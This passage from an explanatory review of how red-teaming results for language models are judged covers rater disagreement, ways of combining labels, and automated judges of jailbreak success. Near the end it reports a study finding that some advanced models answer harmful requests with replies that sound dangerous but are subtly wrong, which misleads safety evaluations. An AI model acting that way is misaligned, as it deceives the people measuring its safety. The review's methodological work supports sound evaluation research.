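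The kinds of harm explain part of the gap. In the Microsoft study, agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and lowest for erasure ($\kappa = 0.18$) and pity ($\kappa = 0.09$). Advice telling a blind person to check a fried egg by touching the hot pan will burn them. It is much harder to settle whether a warm sentence about a disabled colleague's courage is pity. Kim and colleagues think the low agreement reflects real disagreement among disabled people rather than vague guidelines, because raters using the same guidelines agreed about physical harm. But those guidelines could have been clear about physical harm and still vague about pity. The figure for pity also comes from only 11 prompts, or 33 replies, so a few different labels could have changed it noticeably.

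The scale may also matter, though it alone is unlikely to account for a gap as large as the one between Appen and Microsoft. When the four Microsoft raters scored how harmful the prompts were from 1 to 5, one rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Raters like these will often disagree on a yes-or-no label even when they agree which of two items is worse. An alpha that gives partial credit for near misses would make them look more consistent. But when Weidinger and colleagues reduced a four-point scale to two points, alpha fell only from 0.50 to 0.47.

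The raters differed too. Van Doren and Ford trained people for a general rating task, while Kim and colleagues chose people with different disabilities. Each of the Microsoft raters gave the highest scores to prompts about harms close to their own experience.

The material being rated is another likely cause. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score 150 requests to a chatbot for harm, from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. A study with many flat refusals and obviously dangerous replies will contain fewer cases in that range. The Appen study had both, since about 62% of one model's replies were harmful and only about 11% of another's. By contrast, in *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) chose AI-generated images that had divided earlier raters, and agreement was only 0.24.

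Low agreement is common when people rate subjective qualities. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) lists alphas between 0.24 and 0.44 for five sets of ratings, covering safety, toxicity, offensiveness, politeness and doctors' communication with patients. An alpha of 0.80 is therefore unusually high, and a test of subtler harms probably won't match it.

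The lower agreement figure for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the Appen study should also be interpreted with care, because more than half of the disagreements about that model concerned whether a harmless reply was an outright refusal, which has little to do with how dangerous the reply was. Van Doren and Ford blamed the model's frequent refusals, but *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) later reported counts that don't fit this explanation. Outright refusals made up 13% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 63% of those for GPT-4o, the model with the highest agreement. Claude may have declined in ways that were harder to classify, for example by offering a safe alternative.

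For this follow-up, Ford and colleagues sent the same prompts to four newer models and collected another 34,848 ratings from 12 raters. They also reported new agreement figures for the older models. Alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5 was now 0.28 instead of 0.53, a change they don't explain. Gwet's AC2, a statistic less sensitive to lopsided data, was 0.96 for the same model. Raters had given Claude the lowest harm score 89% of the time, so small differences of opinion produced a low alpha, much as rare harm lowered kappa in the worked example. The raters gave identical scores about 64% of the time, which is more often than a reader would guess from the alpha alone and less often than they would guess from the AC2 alone.

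### Four reasons for disagreement

A rater might call the wedding meal plan safe because she misread a day's food as a single meal. Her instructions might not specify whether to imagine an average reader or someone with a history of eating disorders. She might not know how much food an adult needs. Or she might understand all of this and believe that adults are entitled to try drastic diets. The organisers should respond differently in each case, even though she would tick the same box.

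Organisers can detect some mistakes by showing a rater the same output twice. In *Position*, a paper arguing that ratings often don't reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated items in PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One person had scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another had given both 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The researchers examined 44 such cases with a gap of at least 15 points and judged that 57% showed no real opinion. Collecting more ratings per output helps with such errors, because random errors tend to cancel out.

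More ratings don't help if the instructions are vague. Weidinger and colleagues asked raters to explain their scores, and some disagreements turned out to be about the rules. Raters differed over whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule against stereotyping. Some also thought that if an attacker had tricked the model, the attacker was to blame and the model hadn't broken the rule. The organisers could have settled each question by adding a sentence to the instructions.

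Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, found similar problems in 5,372 comments left by the people who rated images for Rastogi and colleagues. The prompt "red paint over man sleeping" had produced a picture of a man who seemed to be covered in blood. Twenty-eight raters marked it as violent and four as not harmful. One commented that without an explanation, people would take the stains for blood, while another pointed out that, according to the prompt, they were paint. These raters may have disagreed only about whether to judge the picture together with its prompt. Others counted distorted faces or poor image quality as harm, although neither fell under the categories of bias, sexual content and violence.

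When raters lack expertise, organisers need to find different raters or give the same ones more information. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals judge medical conversations and fact-checkers judge those about public affairs. Judging outputs about disability can also require specific knowledge. In one prompt from the Microsoft study, an imagined user who felt unsafe leaving the house asked for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A rater who knows nothing about agoraphobia might find a full list helpful, whereas someone who has lived with the condition would recognise that the list could make the fear worse. Organisers can test whether a lack of knowledge was the cause by explaining the condition to the raters who missed the harm and asking them to rate the reply again.

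If raters still disagree after the organisers have dealt with mistakes, vague instructions and gaps in knowledge, they probably have different values or belong to communities with different norms. Kim and colleagues give the example of "handicapped", an official term in French and an offensive one in English. An organiser can raise agreement by writing a rule that makes everyone apply the same standard, but raters who thought the standard was wrong will still think so, and their ratings will no longer show it.

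Expertise and values can be hard to separate. A person who has recovered from anorexia may know better than other raters how a meal plan can trigger a relapse, and may also care more about preventing one. Organisers who want raters with both the knowledge and the concern often recruit by identity, which raises the question of how well identity predicts judgement.

### Does it matter who the rater is?

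Weidinger and colleagues normally had members of the targeted group rate conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, but they also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. Group members judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders ($p < 0.01$). For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.37$). The combined figures for the two rules are unreliable because the outsiders' rate appears as 30% in one place and 39% in another, although it was 41% for each rule separately. Only 17% of the conversations were rated by both group members and outsiders, so part of the gap could come from differences between the conversations.

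The raters' explanations suggest that members of the targeted group and outsiders noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, even if it didn't endorse the remark. This pattern doesn't hold for every group, since many of the Korean graduates who tested for prejudice against *jibangdae* also objected to replies that left bias unchallenged. Whether testers targeted their own group or another made no significant difference to how successful their attacks were.

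To compare many groups at once, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 people in 30 groups of roughly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

The average differences between groups were small. The researchers measured them as the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.50 means no difference. For personal harm, this probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. All these differences were statistically significant, but a large enough study can detect an effect too small to matter. When people estimated the harm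 to others, the probabilities fell to 0.53, 0.52 and 0.502.

Combinations of traits mattered more than single traits. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall, 1.04 for Generation Z and 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z. Agreement across the whole study was so low that even a high ratio doesn't mean members agreed often.

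Small average differences can still change individual labels. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores and compared the results. Panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each tended to flag for bias 24 to 28 images that the other panels passed, or about 5% to 6% of the 450 images in that category. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary red-teaming exercise, because the researchers had chosen images that people disagreed about.

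*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found larger disagreements in a study of online posts. The posts were machine-written statements about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Jewish people, and many were placed in invented online conversations. None came from a red-teaming exercise. The 828 raters were in the United States, and each of the 6,822 posts received six ratings, three from members of the group it described and three from outsiders. Group members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts.

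Some of this disagreement is unrelated to identity. Alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on which group the posts were about, so any two panels of three people would probably have reached different verdicts fairly often. The researchers found statistically significant differences between insiders' and outsiders' ratings, but a comparison with randomly formed panels would show how much of the 27.5% comes from identity.

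In this study, outsiders called posts toxic more often than insiders did, the opposite of what Weidinger and colleagues found for hate speech. The exception was posts about Asian people, where outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. The wording of the question may help explain the reversal. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it described, so outsiders had to guess how other people would feel. Image raters in the study by Rastogi and colleagues generally thought others would find an image more harmful than they did themselves. If people tend to overestimate how much others will mind, outsiders will flag more posts when asked to guess.

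Other studies found that demographics predict very little. Li and colleagues recorded ten demographic facts about each rater and measured traits such as empathy and moral values. These characteristics explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the request explained 27.3%. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation were not significant predictors on their own. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher scores, and more educated people, men and liberals gave lower ones. The researchers note that the study design limited how much of the variation raters' traits could explain, because the requests ranged from harmless to appalling.

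Xu and colleagues also found only a weak link between demographics and ratings in a set of 350 safety items, even though each item had 123 raters. The link was stronger for offensiveness and politeness. Ford and colleagues found no significant effect of gender or age on harm scores, but their 29 raters across both rounds were too few to rule out a modest effect.

These results fit together reasonably well if identity matters mainly for harms aimed at a particular group. Li and colleagues asked about harm in general, and a rater's ethnicity seems less likely to affect their view of bomb-making than their view of a racial insult. Even when a harm targets a group, its members disagree with one another. In the hate-speech comparison, insiders found no violation in half of their ratings, so an organiser who recruits one woman or one Muslim to represent the whole group learns mostly about that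 person's views.

### When the same rater gives a different answer

People's ratings also depend on how a request is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the ratings that Li and colleagues had collected and found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. Most people scored the two versions within 15 points of each other on the 100-point scale, but in 16.7% of cases the gap was more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

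Three pairs are a small sample, and a rater might reasonably see a difference that the researchers overlooked. But raters also made errors that are harder to excuse on four other pairs, in which one request was clearly worse than the other. In 7.9% of cases, the rater scored the milder request more than 15 points higher. In a small survey the researchers ran themselves, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores when the wording changed slightly.

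One explanation is that many people have no opinion about how harmful a request is until someone asks, and then form one from whatever the wording brings to mind. This is a problem for the idea that disagreement reflects different values, because a rater who gives the same request both 100 and 0 has no stable position to respect. For red-teaming, it also means that a model that gives dangerous advice in dry technical language might get a better safety score than one that gives the same advice bluntly.

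When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the panel stricter. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases results towards leniency. But part of the pattern may come from the scale, since a person who gives nearly everything a score above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Discarding the less consistent raters might therefore remove lenient people along with careless ones. Organisers also couldn't screen out inconsistent raters by demographic or psychological traits, which explained almost none of the inconsistency.

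### Turning several opinions into one label

Organisers usually reduce the ratings to one label per output, and the rule they use determines whose view counts. Kim and colleagues publish enough figures to compare several rules on the same replies. Both raters called about 67 replies harmful (calculated from the published percentages), and they disagreed on 143. A fifth rater reviewed the disputed replies and judged 57 harmful and 86 safe.

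| Rule | Harmful replies | Harm rate | Whose view decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters must flag the reply | 67 of 525 | 12.8% | The rater who sees less harm |
| Leave out disputed replies | 67 of 382 | 17.5% | Nobody's, if the raters disagree |
| A fifth rater settles disputes | 124 of 525 | 23.6% | The fifth rater, if the others disagree |
| One flag is enough | 210 of 525 | 40.0% | The rater who sees more harm |

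Kim and colleagues describe adjudication as raising the harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%, but the first figure leaves out every disputed reply and the second includes them. Disputed replies were more than twice as likely to be labelled harmful in the end (57 of 143, or 40%) as those raters agreed on. A company that drops disputed outputs to get clean data may therefore be dropping many of its harmful ones.

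The three models ranked the same with and without the disputed replies, with Llama 4 Maverick having the highest harm rate and Phi-4 the lowest. The rule might therefore not matter much to a developer who only wants to choose between models. But it would matter to one who has promised to release a model only if fewer than 20% of its replies are harmful, because Phi-4's rate was 10.1% without the disputed replies and 16.0% with them, and would have been higher still if one flag had been enough to count a reply as harmful.

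Requiring every rater to flag an output assumes that a false alarm is worse than a missed harm. It gives each rater a veto over the label "harmful". Treating one flag as enough assumes the reverse, and it protects people whose concerns few others share. It also becomes stricter as the panel grows. Suppose that 30% of people would find a particular reply harmful. With three independent raters, the chance that at least one flags it is

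$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%,$$

but with 17 raters it is nearly 100%. A company could then make its model look worse just by paying for more ratings, and it would have an obvious reason not to.

Majority voting gives every rater's vote equal weight. If 30% of raters would flag a reply, the chance that most of a panel flags it is about 22% with three raters and 4% with 17. A larger panel makes the result more predictable, but the 30% are almost always outvoted. This is acceptable if they are mistaken. If they are the people the reply would hurt, the result mostly shows that they are outnumbered. Weidinger and colleagues reject simple majority voting partly for this reason.

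Adjudication gives disputed outputs more attention, but it also gives one person a lot of power. If two raters disagree and a third decides, the outcome is the same as a majority vote among the three. In the Microsoft study, the list of harms came from disabled people, but the adjudicator, who had the final say on more than a quarter of the replies, had experience of red-teaming and none of disability. This person flagged fewer of the subtle harms than raters with relevant experience did. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one adjudicator is a weakness and recommend using several.

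Weidinger and colleagues designed a more careful procedure. Two raters score a conversation on a four-point scale and write down their reasons. If their scores are at least two points apart, an arbitrator reads both explanations, gives a third score and explains it. The arbitrator must meet the same requirements for expertise or group membership as the original raters, and the researchers keep all three scores. They found that arbitrators usually weighed both sides instead of choosing one.

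However, some disagreements about whether the model broke a rule never reach an arbitrator, even though this is what the organisers want to know. If one rater thinks the model probably broke a rule and the other thinks it probably didn't, their scores are only one point apart, so the conversation isn't sent on. The researchers also didn't test whether arbitration produces better labels than a vote. They could have tested this by sending the same disputed conversations to several arbitrators, with and without the written reasons, and checking whether reading the reasons made the arbitrators agree more.

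Organisers can also give more weight to the people whom a harm affects. Suvarna and colleagues go furthest and treat the insiders' rating as the correct answer. Weidinger and colleagues argue that such people both know more about insults to their group and have a stronger claim to judge them. The composition of the panel affects the result in a predictable way. If a share $w$ of the ratings comes from the targeted group, the expected rate of "harmful" ratings is

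$$w \cdot h_{\text{in}} + (1-w) \cdot h_{\text{out}},$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the rates for insiders and outsiders. With the hate-speech figures of 50% and 41%, a panel with one insider in ten would flag about 42% of cases. Organisers who recruit raters at random therefore give a small minority very little influence, even if they never intended to.

Giving affected people more weight doesn't always make a test stricter. In the study of online posts, it would have lowered the number of posts labelled toxic, because insiders generally saw less harm than outsiders. Supporters of the rule should accept either result equally, since they value the insiders' judgement rather than a particular harm rate.

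Organisers who put affected people in charge would still need a way to settle disagreements among them, such as a vote or an adjudicator. The Microsoft raters all had experience of disability, yet they disagreed about 27% of the replies.

The remaining option is to publish the whole distribution of ratings, which shows disagreement that a single label or average hides. Two replies can both average 50, one because every rater gave it 50 and the other because half gave it 0 and half gave it 100. The first reply is mildly worrying to everyone, while the second is fine for some people and terrible for others.

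Publishing every rating can compromise the raters' privacy, especially on a small panel. For this reason, Kim and colleagues plan to release their prompts and the models' replies but not the individual labels. The researchers were among the raters, so readers might have been able to work out who had found what hurtful.

A developer also can't decide what to do from a distribution alone. Weidinger and colleagues accept that some disagreement is legitimate, but they argue that red-teaming has to end in clear recommendations. A company can reach a decision without hiding the disagreement by publishing the distribution together with the threshold it used. It might treat dangerous diet advice as harmful if a fifth of raters flag it, but a rude joke only if half of them do. Anyone who thought a fifth was too high for diet advice could then apply a lower threshold to the same ratings and see how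 the results change.

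## Handing the verdict to software

Software does most of the judging in published red-teaming research. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models and found that 39 used a trained classifier, 35 used a language model as the judge and 14 searched replies for refusal phrases. Only 13 used human raters, often alongside software. An automated judge can label thousands of outputs in the time a person needs for a few dozen, but its labels still depend on choices people made beforehand.

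### Three kinds of automated judge

The simplest judge is a program that checks a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The list that Wan and colleagues took from earlier research has 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not". If the wedding meal plan said "never skip breakfast", the program would count it as a refusal, even if the plan contained far too little food.

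A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to predict the label of new text, so what it detects depends on those examples. OpenAI's Moderation service processes only the reply and checks it against OpenAI's categories, which don't include misinformation. Meta's Llama Guard 3 also processes the request and predicts whether the text is unsafe. The HarmBench classifier predicts whether the reply is a clear instance of the behaviour requested. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier for toxic language, which can miss politely worded instructions for a crime. They dropped it after it flagged three of 1,040 replies and none of the 48 that a person had labelled successful attacks.

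The third kind is a general-purpose language model with written instructions, often called a rubric. Under one published prompt, the model rates the text's "destructiveness or degree of harm" from 1 to 5. Another prompt defines a successful attack and excludes vague or very short replies. Some newer judges divide the work into steps. JADES, which Mu (2026) describes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences that answer each one, scores them and adds up the results.

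### Decisions that people still make

Few researchers define harm themselves. Of the 76 papers, five developed their own definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model that did the judging, and 23 gave none (a few papers combined approaches). Similarly, 53 papers reused an existing list of risks and only four proposed their own. A researcher who downloads a classifier therefore adopts the views of whoever labelled its training data, perhaps without knowing who they were.

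People also write the rubrics, which can take a lot of manual work. For *HelpBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on privacy, safety and security, a researcher drafted a rubric for each question and used it to score one randomly chosen answer, and a second researcher checked the score. The team then compared the software's verdicts with its own and reworded the criteria until agreement stopped improving. The software can now apply that small team's reading of the rubric to any number of answers.

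Writing a rubric gives people less control than they might expect. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 LLM judges to label requests safe or unsafe, first under an ordinary safety policy and then under altered ones. One altered policy counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, though the altered policies required them to change more than 15%. They did about as well with no policy as with the ordinary one, which suggests they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

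When the researchers kept the same definitions but called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Most could also apply an absurd policy that banned only ball sports, so they weren't simply bad at following instructions. Alloula and colleagues conclude that an organisation that intends to judge by its own policy may end up judging by a large AI company's. A clinic that wrote a strict rule about diet advice, for example, couldn't assume that the judge would enforce it.

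Finally, if the judge returns a score, someone has to choose a cutoff. Wan and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 1,040 replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6% (48 replies), while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3% (about 14 replies). The cutoff mattered much less for a second judge, which scored replies from 0 to 10. Its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

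A team can choose a cutoff by checking it against human labels. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability $p$ that a reply is harmful. They defined its confidence as

$$c = \max(p, 1-p)$$

and sent replies with low confidence to a stronger judge. On 100 items with human labels, they looked for the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were right at least 95% of the time, which was 0.93. A reply with a 5% probability of harm therefore passes without a second check, while one with 10% gets another look.

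At that threshold, Jev confidently passed 11.2% of the harmful replies in a larger test. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut this to 1.9%, but the stronger judge then had to check 63% of all replies instead of 19%. Choosing a threshold therefore partly means deciding how much money to spend on finding harmful replies that Jev misses.

### Eight judges and the same replies

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They used two attack methods to put 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a popular dataset, to two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Eight judges, all typical of those used in the reviewed papers, labelled the resulting 2,080 replies. The first author also labelled the 1,040 replies from one attack method by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and found 48 successful attacks. The last two columns of the table count how often each judge disagreed with these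 human labels.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Kappa | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
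| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The lowest rate, 1.9%, and the highest, 7.7%, come from the same 520 Llama 3 replies. Two judges can also produce similar rates while flagging different replies. The GPT-4o judge with the 1-to-5 scale found 48 successes, as many as the human rater, but the human had labelled 16 of those replies failures.

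Simple accuracy hides such errors. OpenAI Moderation matched the human labels on 92% of the replies, but a program that called every reply harmless would have matched on 95%. The moderation service's kappa of 0.21 better reflects how little use the service was for this task.

The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the replies and unanimously accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. As in the Microsoft study of harms to disabled people, much of the harm was in the disputed cases.

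Two of the judges also gave opposite results on which model was more vulnerable to the attack. The HarmBench classifier scored the attack as successful more than twice as often on Llama 2 as on Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation scored it as successful more than twice as often on Llama 3. The human labels showed no significant difference between the two models ($p = 0.66$).

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer by missing 16 of the 26 successful attacks on it, 14 of which involved misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation made the model look more dangerous by flagging 34 replies that the human had not counted as successes. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The service processes the reply without the request, and it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

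Only the difference measured with OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.03$). A researcher who relied on that service could have published a significant result produced almost entirely by polite refusals.

The choice of judge mattered less when the true difference was large. All eight judges found the second attack method more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

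The human labels come from one person, so kappa measures how closely each judge matched that person's standard. The labelling guideline and the instructions for the closest-matching judge both excluded replies that merely discuss a request. A different guideline might have favoured a different judge. The four GPT-4o prompts also differed in several ways, so the study can't show that stating criteria improved the match.

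All the requests were in English and came from one dataset, and the two models date from 2023 and 2024. The results are good evidence about how judges differ, but not about the safety of current models.

### Doing what was asked and causing harm

Some of these disagreements arose because a label can conflate whether the model complied with the request and whether its reply could hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues labelled one case in which a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb, then gave a recipe for sauce. A program that looks for refusals would probably count this as a successful attack. The human rater called it a failed one because the reply neither carried out the request nor posed any danger.

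In another case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the most accurate GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. Llama 3 had partly complied, but hardly anyone would have believed the story.

A model can also agree to a harmful request and then give a useless answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier automated judges greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards. One reason was that the jailbreaks that got a model to comply also tended to make it less capable, so its answers were poor. The paper's own judge, StrongREJECT, gives refusals a score of zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are.

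But a convincing reply can still be wrong. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues found that some advanced models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong or harmless in practice. More capable models did this better. A judge that can't tell whether a chemical procedure would work will count such an answer as a successful attack.

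Whether software should count an answer as harmful when its instructions don't work depends on the purpose of the test. A developer checking whether the model follows its rules may want to count every answer that goes along with a dangerous request, since the next one might be correct. A government estimating how much the model would help a terrorist needs to know whether the instructions work.

Judging harm to ordinary users is a different problem, because the wedding meal plan does what the request asked, and most requests for diet advice deserve a helpful answer. A judge like JADES, built to measure how completely a reply satisfies a harmful request, would give the plan a high score for listing every meal, but it would also give a high score to an equally detailed plan with enough food. To tell the two plans apart, someone would have to write criteria about the person who follows the plan.

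### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain when a comparison is fair. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. Comparing these figures doesn't show which treatment is better, however many patients took part.

They call the first requirement conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each published number must accurately measure the quantity it stands for. To say what that quantity is, they define a threat model more formally than security teams usually do:

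$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

Here $s$ is the true criterion for success, $\mathcal{D}$ describes which harmful requests are of interest and how common each is, and $\mathcal{C}$ covers the conditions, such as what attackers know and what resources they have. With one reply $R$ to each request $P$, the quantity of interest is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(R;P) = 1\right],$$

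the probability that a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ gets a reply that meets the criterion. A real test replaces $s$ with a judge and $\mathcal{D}$ with a list of prompts. Both substitutions can make the measurement invalid, even if the two quantities would have been worth comparing.

The number of attempts affects coherence. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies more random, and counted a prompt as successful if at least one reply was. By that measure, 83% of the prompts succeeded. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, reported a success rate of 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some sophisticated attacks achieve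 little more than repeating the original prompt.

Validity depends on whether the judge makes the same errors on every system. In one earlier study, judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this error with other models. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report a judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method. Anyone who has those rates can then correct the published figure by rearranging the earlier formula:

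$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the two systems in the earlier example, the correction gives $(0.46 - 0.16)/(0.76 - 0.16)$ and $(0.60 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30)$, both equal to 0.5. It requires human labels for a sample from each system. It also becomes unreliable when the judge flags harmless replies almost as often as harmful ones, because the denominator is then close to zero.

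### What automation offers

The strongest argument for automated judges is their low cost. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 items with a new version of Jev for 14 cents. At that price, a team can repeat a test after every change to a model, which it could hardly do with a panel of dietitians.

Software is also more consistent than people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports stable scores from a judge built on Claude Opus 4.5 across three runs of its simulated conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues found that human raters can give very different scores to two versions of the same request. But a consistent judge that is wrong about diet advice will repeat the error every time, whereas the errors of several careless people may partly cancel out.

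Automation can also spare people from reading abuse and instructions for violence, though somebody still has to label the examples used to train and check the judge. The people who labelled data for Alloula and colleagues received a content warning, extra pay and access to mental health support, and could skip anything that distressed them. If a company sends people only the outputs that software flags as suspicious or difficult, fewer people will see such material, but those who do may see it more often.

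### How closely current judges match people

Several studies found that language-model judges and human raters agree closely on simple safe-or-unsafe questions. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between a language-model judge and human raters in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one human rater, on 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two.

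A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, matched human labels on 93% of 200 replies, compared with 82% for Claude Sonnet 5. The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini missed 13 harmful replies and raised one false alarm, so it made the tested model look slightly safer than it was.

Mu compared six ways of judging jailbreaks on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same language model for the five that needed one. JADES came first on both sets, matching the human labels on 92% and 95% of replies, and StrongREJECT came second with 90% and 93%. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. One of these matched the labels on 85.5% of replies in the second set, but more than a third of the jailbreaks it marked as successful were false alarms. JADES may have had an advantage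 on the first set, which its developers created, but it also came first on the second, which the makers of a rival judge created.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four trained judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance. The HarmBench classifier, which had matched people on 88% of Mu's first set, was right on 45% to 58% of replies to unaltered harmful requests, depending on the model. Changing the score cutoff didn't help. For one judge, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

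The two studies' results probably differ mostly because of the replies they chose. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which most judges classify easily, and left many replies that the first judge had wrongly flagged. The result therefore shows that judges perform very badly on difficult outputs, not that they get half of all outputs wrong. These difficult outputs largely determine the success rate when most attacks fail.

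False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless replies is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. One method in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, its success rate was the highest of the methods tested, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms.

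Software has more difficulty matching experts' judgements than those of ordinary raters, and the results depend on the subject. In *FUSE* (2026), a test of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, three experts scored 50 replies for severity and 50 conversations for how well the model had resisted pressure, both from 0 to 100. The automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored severity about 18 points higher and resistance about 24 points higher, so it overstated both the danger of the replies and the model's safety under pressure. It ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, so it could help to compare models. But a rule that blocked release above an average severity of 50 would allow release based on the experts' average of 42 and block it based on the judge's average of 60.

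In mental health, AI judges have sometimes agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that adding GPT-4o to a panel of clinicians changed the panel's reliability only from 0.77 to 0.76. But in the most common type of disagreement between GPT-4o and a clinician, GPT-4o flagged a high potential for harm where the clinician saw best practice.

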